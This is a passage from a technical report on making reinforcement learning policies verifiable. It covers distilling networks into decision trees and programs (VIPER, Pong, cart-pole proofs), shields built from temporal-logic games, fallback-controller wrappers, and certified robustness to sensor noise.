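The simplest way to imitate a network is to record its actions in the states it visits and fit a tree to the record. But the tree's first mistake may lead to a state the network never visits, where the record has no examples. An earlier method, DAgger, solves this by running the tree and recording what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) extracted about 40,000 small policies and found that DAgger clearly outperformed simple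 imitation.

VIPER adds a weight for each state:

1. Run the current policy several times. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label each visited state with the network's action, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the data, choosing a state more often if a mistake there could cost more.
4. Fit a new tree to this set with a standard algorithm.
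5. Repeat, and at the end keep the tree that performs best in validation.

The weight of a state s is

V(s) − min over a of Q(s,a)

where V(s) is the value of following the network from s, and Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a first and then following the network. The weight is the loss from the worst possible mistake. In the three-cell corridor from the start of the report, it is 0.81 − 0 = 0.81 in the top cell, 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171 in the middle cell and 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 in the bottom cell. If the data contain each cell equally often, 69% of the training set will come from the top cell. A tree that is too small to get every cell right will then tend to get the top one right.

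A deep Q-network estimates these values directly. Policy-gradient methods such as Reinforce train networks that output action probabilities instead. For these networks, VIPER uses the logarithm of an action's probability in place of its value.

In Pong, the weights made the trees much smaller. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. However, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that on the original Atari version of the game, trees of equal size did about equally well with and without the weights. They suggest several possible reasons, including poor value estimates from their networks and the different kind of test their trees used.

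### A bound relative to the network

Bastani and colleagues proved a performance bound for Q-DAgger, an idealised version of VIPER. For runs of T steps and enough rounds of training, with high probability at least one of the resulting policies has an expected return no more than

Tε + a term that grows at most logarithmically

below the network's. Here ε is the average weighted error, over the collected states, of the best policy of the permitted kind.

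The proof of the bound replaces the network with the tree one step at a time. Suppose the tree controls the first t steps of a run and the network controls the rest. Letting the tree control one more step reduces the return by V(s) − Q(s,a) on average, where s is the state at that step and a is the tree's action. Adding these reductions over all T steps gives the difference between the network's return and the tree's.

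This total can be very different from the number of disagreements. In an example from the paper, with T = 30, the network moves left eight times and then down, for a reward of 30. A policy that always moves left disagrees with it only once, but reaches a dead end and earns nothing. A policy that always moves right disagrees nine times and earns more than 29. VIPER's weights don't capture this difference, because they are based on the worst possible mistake in each state. An invalid move ends the run with no reward, so all the states where either policy disagrees have the same weight, 30, and the policy that earns nothing still has the lower weighted error.

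The proof also requires a training method with guarantees that no known method for decision trees provides. VIPER instead uses a heuristic, refitting the tree to all the data in each round. Even for Q-DAgger, the bound only limits how much worse the policy can be than the network, so a policy that closely imitates a bad network can be just as bad.

### Pong, from a deep Q-network

For Atari Pong, the network was a DQN that plays from images and wins every game 21–0. The tree has 769 nodes and instead receives seven numbers that describe the ball and the agent's paddle. It also averaged a perfect 21 points.

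Bastani and colleagues calculated the tree's robustness at five random states. Each calculation took less than 2.9 seconds. The tree's decision stayed the same when every input changed by up to a certain amount, which ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 across the states. For comparison, they trained a separate network on the same seven inputs with policy gradients and checked it with Reluplex, the verifier from the ACAS Xu study. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the points and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

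The comparison doesn't involve the DQN itself, and its times depend on the two tools used as well as the two kinds of policy. Kohler and colleagues object to using such times as evidence that trees are inherently simpler, because the tools for trees and networks are so different. The practical advantage is still large, since a developer has to use one of the available tools.

The tree's robustness at five states doesn't prove that it wins. Proving that would require a model of how the game responds to each action, which Bastani and colleagues didn't have for Atari Pong.

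### A simplified Pong, with a proof for all time

They therefore built a simpler game in which a wall replaces the opponent. The ball bounces without friction on a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves an 8-unit-long paddle along the bottom. The game ends if the ball gets past the paddle.

A network trained with policy gradients survived all 250 steps in each of 50 test games, and so did a 31-node tree that VIPER extracted from it. To show that the tree never loses, it is enough to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because a game of any length is then a series of such stretches. Forty steps are enough for the ball to cross the screen twice, assuming it moves vertically by at least one unit per step.

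Both the tree and the ball's motion are linear within each of a finite number of regions, so the whole claim can be written as a formula of linear inequalities. Z3, a general-purpose solver, found a case that violates the claim. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss the ball.

Bastani and colleagues found two ways to fix this. One adds a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the problem region. The other lengthens the paddle from 8 units to 9, which changes the game rather than the policy. With either fix, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

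The original network did not lose from the position where the tree lost, so the mistake came from copying the network into a tree. But Bastani and colleagues could not say whether the network would lose from some other position.

### Cart-pole and Lyapunov functions

In the first cart-pole experiment, the cart has to move to the right while keeping the pole upright. A tree with one test and two leaves was enough for a perfect score of 200. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and under a linear approximation of the physics.

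A ten-step check covers a small part of a run. König and colleagues found actual failures in two cart-pole trees, both of which came from VIPER and passed such a check.

In a second experiment, Bastani and colleagues asked whether a controller brings the pole and cart to rest. A system is stable around a goal state if it approaches that state from everywhere in some surrounding region. The usual way to prove this is to find a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V to each state and has three properties in that region:

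- V is 0 at the goal.
- V is positive everywhere else.
- V decreases as the system moves, until it reaches the goal.

V acts like the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction. If V decreases from every state where it is at most some number ρ, except the goal, the system stays within that set of states and approaches the goal. For example, if a quantity s changes at the rate −s, V = s² works because it changes at the rate −2s². The proof covers all future time without simulating any runs.

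The policy-gradient network and the tree extracted from it both scored 200, but neither was stable. A controller can score 200 just by keeping the pole above a certain height. Both controllers could also only push left or right with a fixed force, so they kept disturbing the pole even when it was upright.

To get a stable tree, Bastani and colleagues imitated a different controller, which a classical method called iLQR calculates from a model of the physics. The new tree has three nodes and a formula for the force at each leaf. They used a polynomial approximation of the physics to find a Lyapunov function for the tree in 3.9 seconds. The stable region includes every state whose position, angle and two speeds are all within 0.03 of the goal.

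The argument has a gap. V applies to the formula at one leaf, so the set on which V decreases should fit inside that leaf's box. Bastani and colleagues instead use the overlap between the set and the box, but a run could leave the overlap while V is still decreasing.

Their results can be summarised as follows:

| Task | What the tree imitates | Nodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | Deep Q-network | 769 | Robustness calculated at five states |
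| Simplified Pong | Policy-gradient network | 31 | Never loses, after a fix |
| Cart-pole, moving right | Policy-gradient network | 3 | Pole stays up for ten steps in a linear model |
| Cart-pole, balancing | Policy-gradient network | not given | Not stable |
| Cart-pole, balancing | iLQR controller | 3 | Stable near the goal in a polynomial model |

The only tree that came from deep Q-learning has no guarantee about a whole game, and the stable tree didn't come from a learned network.

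Some researchers now train a neural network to serve as the Lyapunov function, but Marzari and colleagues point out that this network must also be verified.

### Does the proof carry over to the network?

If the tree and the network chose the same action in every state the tree can reach, they would produce the same runs, and any proof about the tree's behaviour would hold for the network too. A verifier could try to prove this one leaf at a time, by checking that the network takes the leaf's action throughout the leaf's box. But the boundaries between a network's actions usually don't follow the boxes' edges, so the check would almost always find disagreements.

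Partial agreement gives a weaker bound. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, consider a tree that disagrees with the network in a fraction ε of decisions. Over a run of H steps, the chance of at least one disagreement is at most Hε, and until the first disagreement the two runs are identical. If the tree fails with probability p, the network therefore fails with probability at most

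p + Hε

They applied this to simulated drones that cooperate to catch targets on a grid. The networks were trained with a policy-gradient method, and the tree for each drone had about 1,800 tests. The trees matched the networks in 97.9% of decisions, so ε is 0.021. Over 200 steps, Hε is 4.2, which is useless as a bound on a probability because it is greater than 1. If disagreements were independent, a tree and its network would agree at every step in only 1.4% of runs.

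The analysis of the trees gave a collision probability of 0.3%, below the required 1%. The bound guarantees 1% for the networks too only if the trees disagree with them in at most one decision in about 28,600.

Farooq and Iqbal instead simulated the networks in 10,000 runs and found collisions in 0.2%. They conclude that the safety results transfer from the trees to the networks. The simulation is good evidence about the networks, but that evidence doesn't depend on the trees. The 0.3% is also an estimate, because the analysis covers two drones at a time and uses sampled data to model the others.

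A developer who needs the proof to apply to the deployed system can deploy the tree instead of the network. Or the developer can keep the network and guard it with a separate safety system, which doesn't require a tree that copies the network.

### Repairing a tree with counterexamples

Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong tree by hand and suggested automating such repairs. VESPA, by König and colleagues, automates them for trees trained directly by reinforcement learning. These trees aren't copied from a network, so there is no need to ask whether a proof about the tree also holds for a network.

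Like Bacci and Parker's method, VESPA follows boxes of states from step to step and splits them where the policy's action changes. If a box leaves the safe region, VESPA traces it back to an earlier point when the tree might still have avoided the failure. Half of the next training runs start in these earlier regions, and the verifier then checks the new tree.

On cart-pole, training with counterexamples raised the average number of steps for which a tree was proved safe from 64 to at least 93, compared with 85 for the same amount of training without them. The verifier proved no tree safe for the full 200 steps, mostly because it ran out of memory. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

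The results were better for a car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 attempts, VESPA produced a tree that provably gets the car to the top within 200 steps from every starting position, compared with 46 without counterexamples. This task has only two state variables, and König and colleagues note that verification becomes harder as the number of variables and the size of the tree grow.

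### Programs that drive a car

A tree with fixed actions at its leaves is awkward for steering, which needs a continuous range of values. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) instead extracts short programs that imitate a network driving in a racing simulator. The network was trained with DDPG, a relative of deep Q-learning for continuous actions.

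A person first supplies a template, which in this case allowed "if" statements that choose between standard feedback controllers. These controllers respond to the size of an error, its recent total and how fast it is changing. The search then looks for conditions and constants that bring the program's outputs close to the network's. Like VIPER, it adds situations that the program itself encounters to those used for the comparison. Without this step, no program completed a lap.

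The resulting program for acceleration fits in three lines and uses only two of the 29 sensors. It sets a target engine-speed reading of 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise.

The programs were slower than the network but coped better with changes:

| Test | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time, easier track | 54.3 s | 61.6 s |
| Lap time, harder track | 109.7 s | 158.9 s |
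| Four tracks not used in training | Crashed on all four | Completed all four |
| Distance on the easier track with two key sensors failing half the time | 21 m | 1,976 m |

Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine-speed readings have barely changed over the last few steps, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They proved a similar property for steering, as well as limits on the size of the commands, though the simulator already enforces tighter limits. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) later gave another smoothness proof for a program in the same simulator.

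None of these properties ensures that the car stays on the track. Proving that would require a model of the car and the road. The proofs also apply only to the programs. Verma and colleagues considered the network, which had layers of 600 units, too large for the verifiers of the time.

### A Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

An extracted tree can be useful even without a proof, because people can read it. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained small networks on the positions of objects in Atari games and used VIPER to turn them into trees. The Pong tree based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position.

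This strategy works because the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. The height of the opponent's paddle is more than 99% correlated with the height of the ball, so an agent can score well by following either.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Their own agents' scores fell to the level of random play, and so did those of separately trained networks that play from images. Further tests with deep Q-networks gave similar results. Maps of which parts of the image influenced the networks had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

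Even a network that follows the ball might play badly when the opponent's paddle is missing, because the image is unfamiliar. A second test avoids this by leaving the opponent visible but stopping it after it returns the ball. Kohler and colleagues report that many policies fail this test as well.

The tree led to a discovery about the networks only because Delfosse and colleagues then tested the networks themselves. VIPER's original Pong tree couldn't have had this flaw, because its seven inputs don't include the opponent's paddle, although the input to the DQN it imitated included both paddles.

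In their 2024 paper, Kohler and colleagues fixed the problem by editing one of a program's six tests so that it used the height of the ball instead of the height of the opponent's paddle. The program played as well as before in the normal game and no longer failed when the opponent stopped moving. In Seaquest, where the submarine is supposed to rescue divers, they added one line that sends it to the surface once it has picked up a diver. The share of games with at least one rescue rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. They tested both edits by playing the games and did not formally verify them.

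### How small can a tree be?

The programs in that paper have at most 64 nodes, far fewer than VIPER's 769. One reason is that their tests can compare two inputs. For example, they can decide whether the ball is above the paddle with one test of the difference in height. An ordinary tree tests one input at a time, so it has to approximate this comparison with many tests.

With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the networks in six of eight Atari games, but they fell short in Tennis and on two simulated walking robots. In a 2025 study, Kohler and colleagues found small trees that play Pong well, but none of their extracted policies reached the target score in Seaquest, where the state consists of 180 numbers. They ran a verifier only on small neural networks, with randomly generated queries, so the study contains no proofs about the trees.

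Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, started with larger trees of up to 1,024 leaves and then cut them down. Before any pruning, the loss from copying already varied widely:

| Task | Training method | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | DQN | −101 | −102 |
| CartPole | PPO | 500 | 488 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 149 | 233 |
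| HalfCheetah | SAC | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | SAC | 3,917 | 1,815 |

SAC, like PPO, trains a policy directly with the help of value estimates. In LunarLander the tree did better than its teacher network, possibly because the network had overfitted. Performance dropped most on the two simulated robots, where 1,024 leaves were probably too few.

Their most successful pruning method removes the nodes that the policy visits least often. After each cut it runs the policy again, and it reverses the cut if the score has dropped too far. This reduced the CartPole tree to six leaves without lowering the score.

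This criterion is risky for safety because a branch that handles a rare emergency is one of the least visited, and a limited number of test runs may never use it. Ringer and Tokic did no formal verification, though a smaller tree would be easier to verify.

### From pixels to objects

None of these trees and programs works directly on images. Each test in a tree compares a single input with a number, and the brightness of one pixel gives little information about where the ball is. A tree that took 28,224 pixel values as input, as the Atari DQN does, would need an enormous number of tests to recognise a ball in every possible position.

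The Atari trees therefore receive a list of objects and their coordinates. Delfosse and colleagues, like Kohler and colleagues, used software that reads these from the console's memory. A robot with a camera has no such memory, so it would need another program, probably a neural network, to find the objects. A proof about the tree would take the coordinates as given, so it would not cover that program's mistakes.

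To see how much such mistakes matter, Delfosse and colleagues hid each object 5% of the time and added random errors of a few pixels to the positions. Networks trained on this noisy data did about as well as before in every game tested except Kangaroo. But the researchers tested networks that use object positions, not the extracted trees.

The list of objects can also leave out something important. If it doesn't include the oxygen gauge in Seaquest, no tree can learn to surface when oxygen runs low. In Ms. Pac-Man, the list may leave out the maze walls as background, but an agent can't find its way without them.

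Bastani and colleagues consider it reasonable to require a symbolic description for safety-critical systems, since most proofs about behaviour need a symbolic model of the environment anyway. Engineers already have such a description for a pendulum or an aircraft. But before VIPER could be applied to a street seen through a camera, someone would have to decide which objects the description should include.

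## Shields and fallback controllers: guaranteeing the system around the network

A developer can also leave the network unverified and limit what it can do. A separate program, which Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield, checks every action before it takes effect and replaces any that could lead to a violation of the safety requirement. The proof concerns the shield and a model of the environment, so it holds for any network, including one that is still training.

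### Rules that a shield can enforce

Alshiekh and colleagues write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every step from now on", F means "at some step from now on", and X means "at the next step". Their running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and has an inflow valve. The rule that the tank never runs dry or overflows is

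G(level > 0) and G(level < 100)

To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the rule for closing it is

G( (open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close) )

A shield can enforce only rules whose violations show up after finitely many steps. Manganaris and colleagues describe an office robot that must never enter the conference room while it is busy and must eventually visit the break room. A shield can enforce the first requirement but not the second, because the robot could always visit the break room later, so no single action breaks the rule.

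The shield also needs a model of the environment, but the model can be coarse as long as it includes everything that might happen. The tank's model only has to specify that inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and that outflow is between 0 and 1. The shield blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. Below 4 litres it keeps the valve open, because closing it for three seconds could drain 3 litres.

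### A game on five cells

The method finds the safe actions by solving a game between the agent and the environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the agent has a strategy that keeps the run in safe states whatever the environment does.

Suppose a robot and a guard move around a 2 × 2 block of cells, with an alcove to the left of the top-left cell. Each turn, the robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, and then the guard does the same. The rule is that they are never in the same cell, and the model allows the guard any move. There are 25 combined positions. The solution works backwards from the five in which the two have collided:

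1. If the robot is in the alcove and the guard is in the top-left cell, the robot has lost. The guard can reach it if it stays, and leaving means running into the guard.
2. If the robot is in the alcove and the guard is in the top-right or bottom-left cell, the robot has also lost. If it stays, the guard moves to the top-left cell, which leads to the first case. If it leaves, the guard catches it at once.
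3. No other position is lost. In the block, the robot can always reach the cell diagonally opposite the guard, which is two moves away from the guard. If the guard is in the alcove, the robot only has to keep out of the top-left cell.

The shield blocks every action that would let the guard force a lost position. For a robot in the top-left cell, this leaves the following actions:

| Guard's position | Allowed actions |
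|---|---|
| Bottom right | Stay |
| Top right | Down |
| Bottom left | Right |
| Alcove | Right or down |

The robot is never allowed to enter the alcove. If it entered while the guard was in the bottom-right cell, they would not collide until the guard's third move, so a check of the next two turns would miss the danger.

The example also shows how much the shield depends on the model. If the guard only walks clockwise around the block, the alcove is safe and the shield blocks it unnecessarily. If the guard can sometimes move two cells at once, the proof no longer applies. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the shield stops blocking actions once the environment does something the model rules out.

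### What Alshiekh and colleagues proved

They proved that the shield always leaves at least one action available and that the system never breaks the rule, provided the environment behaves as the model allows. They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far could then cause a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards.

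The shield can act before or after the network chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of allowed actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest value as estimated by the deep Q-network. The maximum in the training target should then include only allowed actions, because otherwise the estimates would include rewards the agent can't collect.

In the second arrangement, the network chooses freely and the shield replaces unsafe choices. This also works for an already trained network, without retraining. If training continues, the developer can either penalise the blocked action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. The network may keep preferring unsafe actions with either method, so the shield has to remain after training.

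An environment with a shield is still a Markov decision process, with fewer actions in some states. Tabular Q-learning therefore converges under its usual conditions to the best policy the shield permits, as long as the learner can observe the shield's internal state. Deep Q-learning gets no convergence guarantee from this, but the safety proof doesn't depend on convergence.

### Shielded deep Q-networks

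Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two deep Q-networks. The first learned to drive a car clockwise around a block. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5°, and its network received the car's position and heading. The shield needed only data on which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. At its maximum turning rate, the car follows a circle with a radius of about 23 pixels, so the 60-pixel distance left it room to turn away. Computing the shield took two seconds.

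Without the shield, the car earned more reward as training went on but was still crashing at the end. With the shield and no penalty for blocked actions, it learned faster and never crashed.

The second network played Seaquest from images. One rule required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out. The other forbade it to surface without any divers while it still had enough oxygen. The shielded network scored about as well as the unshielded one and never broke either rule. Neither rule covers enemy fire, so the submarine wasn't necessarily safe. The shield also got the depth, oxygen level and number of divers from the simulator rather than from the image.

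A more recent paper, *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), tested a shield on a version of MountainCar, the task of driving a car out of a valley. The paper uses data to estimate a set of states in which the car can probably remain, and builds the shield from that set. The shield made a deep Q-network safer and raised the share of runs that reached the goal. With SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, it made every run safe, but slightly fewer reached the goal.

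*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) used DreamerV2, an agent that learns its own model of the game. The table gives the figures for SARSA and DreamerV2:

| Task and agent | Measure | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, SARSA | Fully safe runs | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| MountainCar, SARSA | Runs that reached the goal | 23 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
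| Assault, DreamerV2 | Violations in training | 11,726 | 8,579 |
| Assault, DreamerV2 | Best score | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| Seaquest, DreamerV2 | Violations in training | 15,697 | 4,889 |
| Seaquest, DreamerV2 | Best score | 11,400 | 7,040 |

The approximate shield reduced violations but still allowed thousands, so it gives no guarantee. The Atari scores are weak evidence either way because the researchers didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds.

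### Does a shield lower the reward?

A shield must reduce the best achievable return when the best policy breaks the rule. In the corridor whose middle cell is a doorway that must stay clear, a shield that blocks the doorway reduces the best return, starting from the top cell, from 0.81 to 0. Any other way of enforcing the rule would cause the same loss, but a shield avoids the need to find a penalty large enough to work.

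A shield can also help learning, because the agent spends less time on disastrous actions. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, an unshielded learner with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward, while a shielded one did. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Shielded and unshielded methods performed equally well with large datasets, but the shielded methods did much better in their worst 1% of runs when datasets were small. However, in all four of the paper's test problems, only unsafe states carried a negative reward, so safety and reward rarely conflicted.

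*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) suggests that safety and score are often nearly independent. It defines 43 safety properties for Atari games and finds that the best deep reinforcement learning agents violated some of them in every game examined, though rarely. A shield that searches a limited number of steps ahead made the agents safer but raised their scores only marginally, so training for score gives an agent little reason to learn to avoid violations. The limited search also weakens the guarantee, because the shield can't rule out violations that lie beyond the steps it searches.

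### Getting a model

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of shielding is that it needs a model, and they argue that this is unavoidable. If an action is safe in some states and unsafe in others, the shield needs a model to tell those states apart. But they point out that the model can leave out whatever doesn't affect the safety rule. The Seaquest shield, for example, doesn't need to model the enemies.

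Another approach is to learn the model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines ordinary Q-learning with a shield that is recomputed every 1,000 episodes from the transitions seen so far. The method accounts for uncertainty in the estimated probabilities by using the worst case within a range. An expert no longer has to write the model, but the shield's protection depends on the data, which are most limited at the start of training.

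The size of the game is a harder problem to avoid. The tank's game has only 602 states. On a grid of 15 × 9 cells, a robot and one freely moving opponent have 18,225 combined positions, and with three opponents there are about 332 million. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shielding mainly in small, discrete problems. The Atari and driving examples have larger state spaces, but they either reduce the state to a few relevant facts or give up the guarantee that the system stays safe for all time.

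In a random environment, a strict shield may block every action because none is certain to be safe. On a slippery floor, for example, every move near lava carries some risk. The shield in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore blocks actions according to a risk threshold of 1% or 0.1%. The shielded agent kept its distance from the lava and had only a few accidents. The unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it slipped into the lava throughout training.

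Limiting the risk of each action doesn't by itself limit the risk of a whole run. If each of 1,000 steps carries an independent 0.1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) studies how to guarantee a chosen level of safety, and compares its shields with earlier ones on safety and on how many actions they allow. Its tests include agents that ignore safety, which is appropriate because the guarantee is meant to hold for any network.

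### Learned certificates

For continuous systems such as cars, a barrier function can replace the solved game. It assigns each state a number h that is negative in every unsafe state. From every state with h ≥ 0, some action keeps h at or above 0. If the system starts with h ≥ 0 and the controller always picks such an action, the system never reaches an unsafe state. For a car approaching a cliff, h could be the remaining distance minus the braking distance. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, the braking distance is 40 metres, so h reaches 0 when the cliff is 40 metres away.

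Engineers can often derive such a function from the physics. When they can't, researchers train a neural network to serve as the barrier function, or as a Lyapunov function for stability. This network needs its own proof, based on a model of how the car moves. If the network's value for h is 10 metres too high at that speed, the car starts braking 30 metres from the edge and goes over. Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates shift the work of verification rather than eliminate it. That work may still be easier, because the proof only has to cover single steps.

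### A fallback that is known to reach the goal

Shields can't enforce requirements such as "eventually reach the goal". *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) addresses such requirements with a second controller. Engineers often have a simple controller that reliably reaches the goal but is slow or wasteful. The paper's method, CALF-Wrapper, uses this controller as a fallback and lets a trained network act only when progress seems good.

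The wrapper needs an estimate of the value of each state, which many training methods already produce. For a deep Q-network, the largest output would serve. The wrapper stores a benchmark, which starts as the estimated value of the first state. At each step outside the goal region, it does the following:

1. If the current estimate exceeds the benchmark by at least a threshold ν, the network acts and the current estimate becomes the new benchmark.
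2. Otherwise, the network still acts with a certain probability, which shrinks over time.
3. In all other cases, the fallback acts.

By default, the fallback controller acts whenever the system is inside the goal region. The wrapper changes neither the network nor its training, and it needs no model of the environment.

The proof shows that the network eventually stops acting. Each use of the first rule raises the benchmark by at least ν, and the wrapper caps the estimates, so this can happen only finitely many times. The probabilities in the second rule have a finite sum, so with probability 1 it also applies only finitely often. From some point on, therefore, only the fallback acts. If it reaches the goal from every state with probability at least 1 − ε, the combined system does too.

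This argument doesn't require accurate value estimates. Even the inflated estimates of a deep Q-network would not weaken the guarantee once capped. The assumption about the fallback is the demanding one, because the fallback must reach the goal from every state, including any state in which the network might leave the system. A controller that can balance a pole only when the pole starts nearly upright would not qualify.

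Eventually reaching the goal may also take a long time. In the pendulum test, the cap was 0 and ν was about 0.0155. With a starting estimate of −300, the first rule could let the network act more than 19,000 times, while an episode lasted 200 steps. If the fallback also approaches the goal at a known average rate from every state, a second theorem gives a lower bound on the probability of arriving by a given time.

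Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper on four simulated tasks, with networks trained by PPO and TD3, an actor-critic method for continuous actions. They recommend a setting called Guarded, in which the second rule selects the network in about 10% of steps. The table gives the average return, and the share of 100 episodes that ended in the goal region, for their best-trained networks:

| Task | Fallback alone | Network alone | Guarded wrapper |
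|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373, 100% | −341, 77% | −203, 100% |
| Cart-pole, swinging the pole up | −763, 100% | −625, 92% | −481, 100% |
| Underwater vehicle | −660, 100% | −539, 100% | −498, 100% |

The wrapper did better than either controller alone, although its advantage over the network on cart-pole was not statistically significant. In the fourth task, where a robot can collect treasure on its way to the goal, the average return was −30 with the fallback alone and 33 with the wrapper.

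The guarantee held even with a badly trained network, but the return was poor. An early version of the underwater network reached the goal in 5% of episodes. The Guarded wrapper raised this to 100%, but its average return was −1,889, much worse than the fallback's −660. More permissive settings sometimes left the fallback too little time to reach the goal. With one of them, the treasure robot reached the goal in only 6% of its 1,000-step episodes, even with a well-trained network. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which has no deadline for reaching the goal.

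The wrapper also does nothing to prevent accidents on the way. Malaniya and colleagues state that their results don't establish collision avoidance or any other safety constraint. The older Simplex architecture is closer to a shield in this respect. It switches to a certified backup controller when a monitor predicts a loss of safety, so it needs a reliable monitor as well as a backup.

### Choosing an action when the sensors are noisy

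A shield that receives the wrong state may allow the wrong action. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) addresses sensor errors of a known maximum size. Its method, CARRL, uses bound propagation to calculate a proven lower limit on the value a trained deep Q-network estimates for each action, across every state that could have produced the current reading. It then takes the action with the highest lower limit.

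Suppose a vehicle's network gives "straight on" a value of 0.8 at the measured position and "swerve" a value of 0.65. Within the sensor's margin of error, the value of "straight on" could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and that of "swerve" from 0.6 to 0.7. An ordinary deep Q-network would go straight on, while CARRL swerves. CARRL also certifies that, in the true state, the network's estimate for the chosen action is at most 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 below its highest estimate.

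This certificate concerns the network's estimates, which Everett and colleagues assume equal Q* after training. If the estimates are only within e of Q*, the possible loss grows from 0.3 to 0.3 + 2e, and nobody knows e for an ordinary deep Q-network. The certificate also covers only one decision. Even with perfect estimates, losses of 0.3 at every step could total 0.3/(1 − γ), or 30 at γ = 0.99. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) instead certifies lower bounds on the expected utility of the total reward.

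The method also needs a firm limit on the sensor error. For normally distributed errors, Everett and colleagues suggest a limit of two standard deviations. This covers about 95% of readings, so roughly one in 20 would fall outside the guarantee.

In experiments, CARRL recovered much of the performance lost to bad readings. On cart-pole, an attack that shifted each input by up to 0.075 cut the ordinary network's score from 200 to 105. CARRL restored it to 200 when it allowed for errors of up to 0.1. Its calculation took 0.68 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.24 for the network alone. In Pong, an attacker moved the ball's image down by up to seven pixels. CARRL ran the network on every possible ball position and did best when the largest shift it allowed for roughly matched the attacker's limit.

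Assuming too large an error made the system overcautious. In a simulation where a vehicle had to pass another moving agent, assuming a moderate maximum error reduced collisions. When the assumed maximum was 2 metres, the vehicle moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues attribute this partly to the network, because very cautious actions can take the vehicle into situations unlike those in its training, where the network's value estimates are less reliable.
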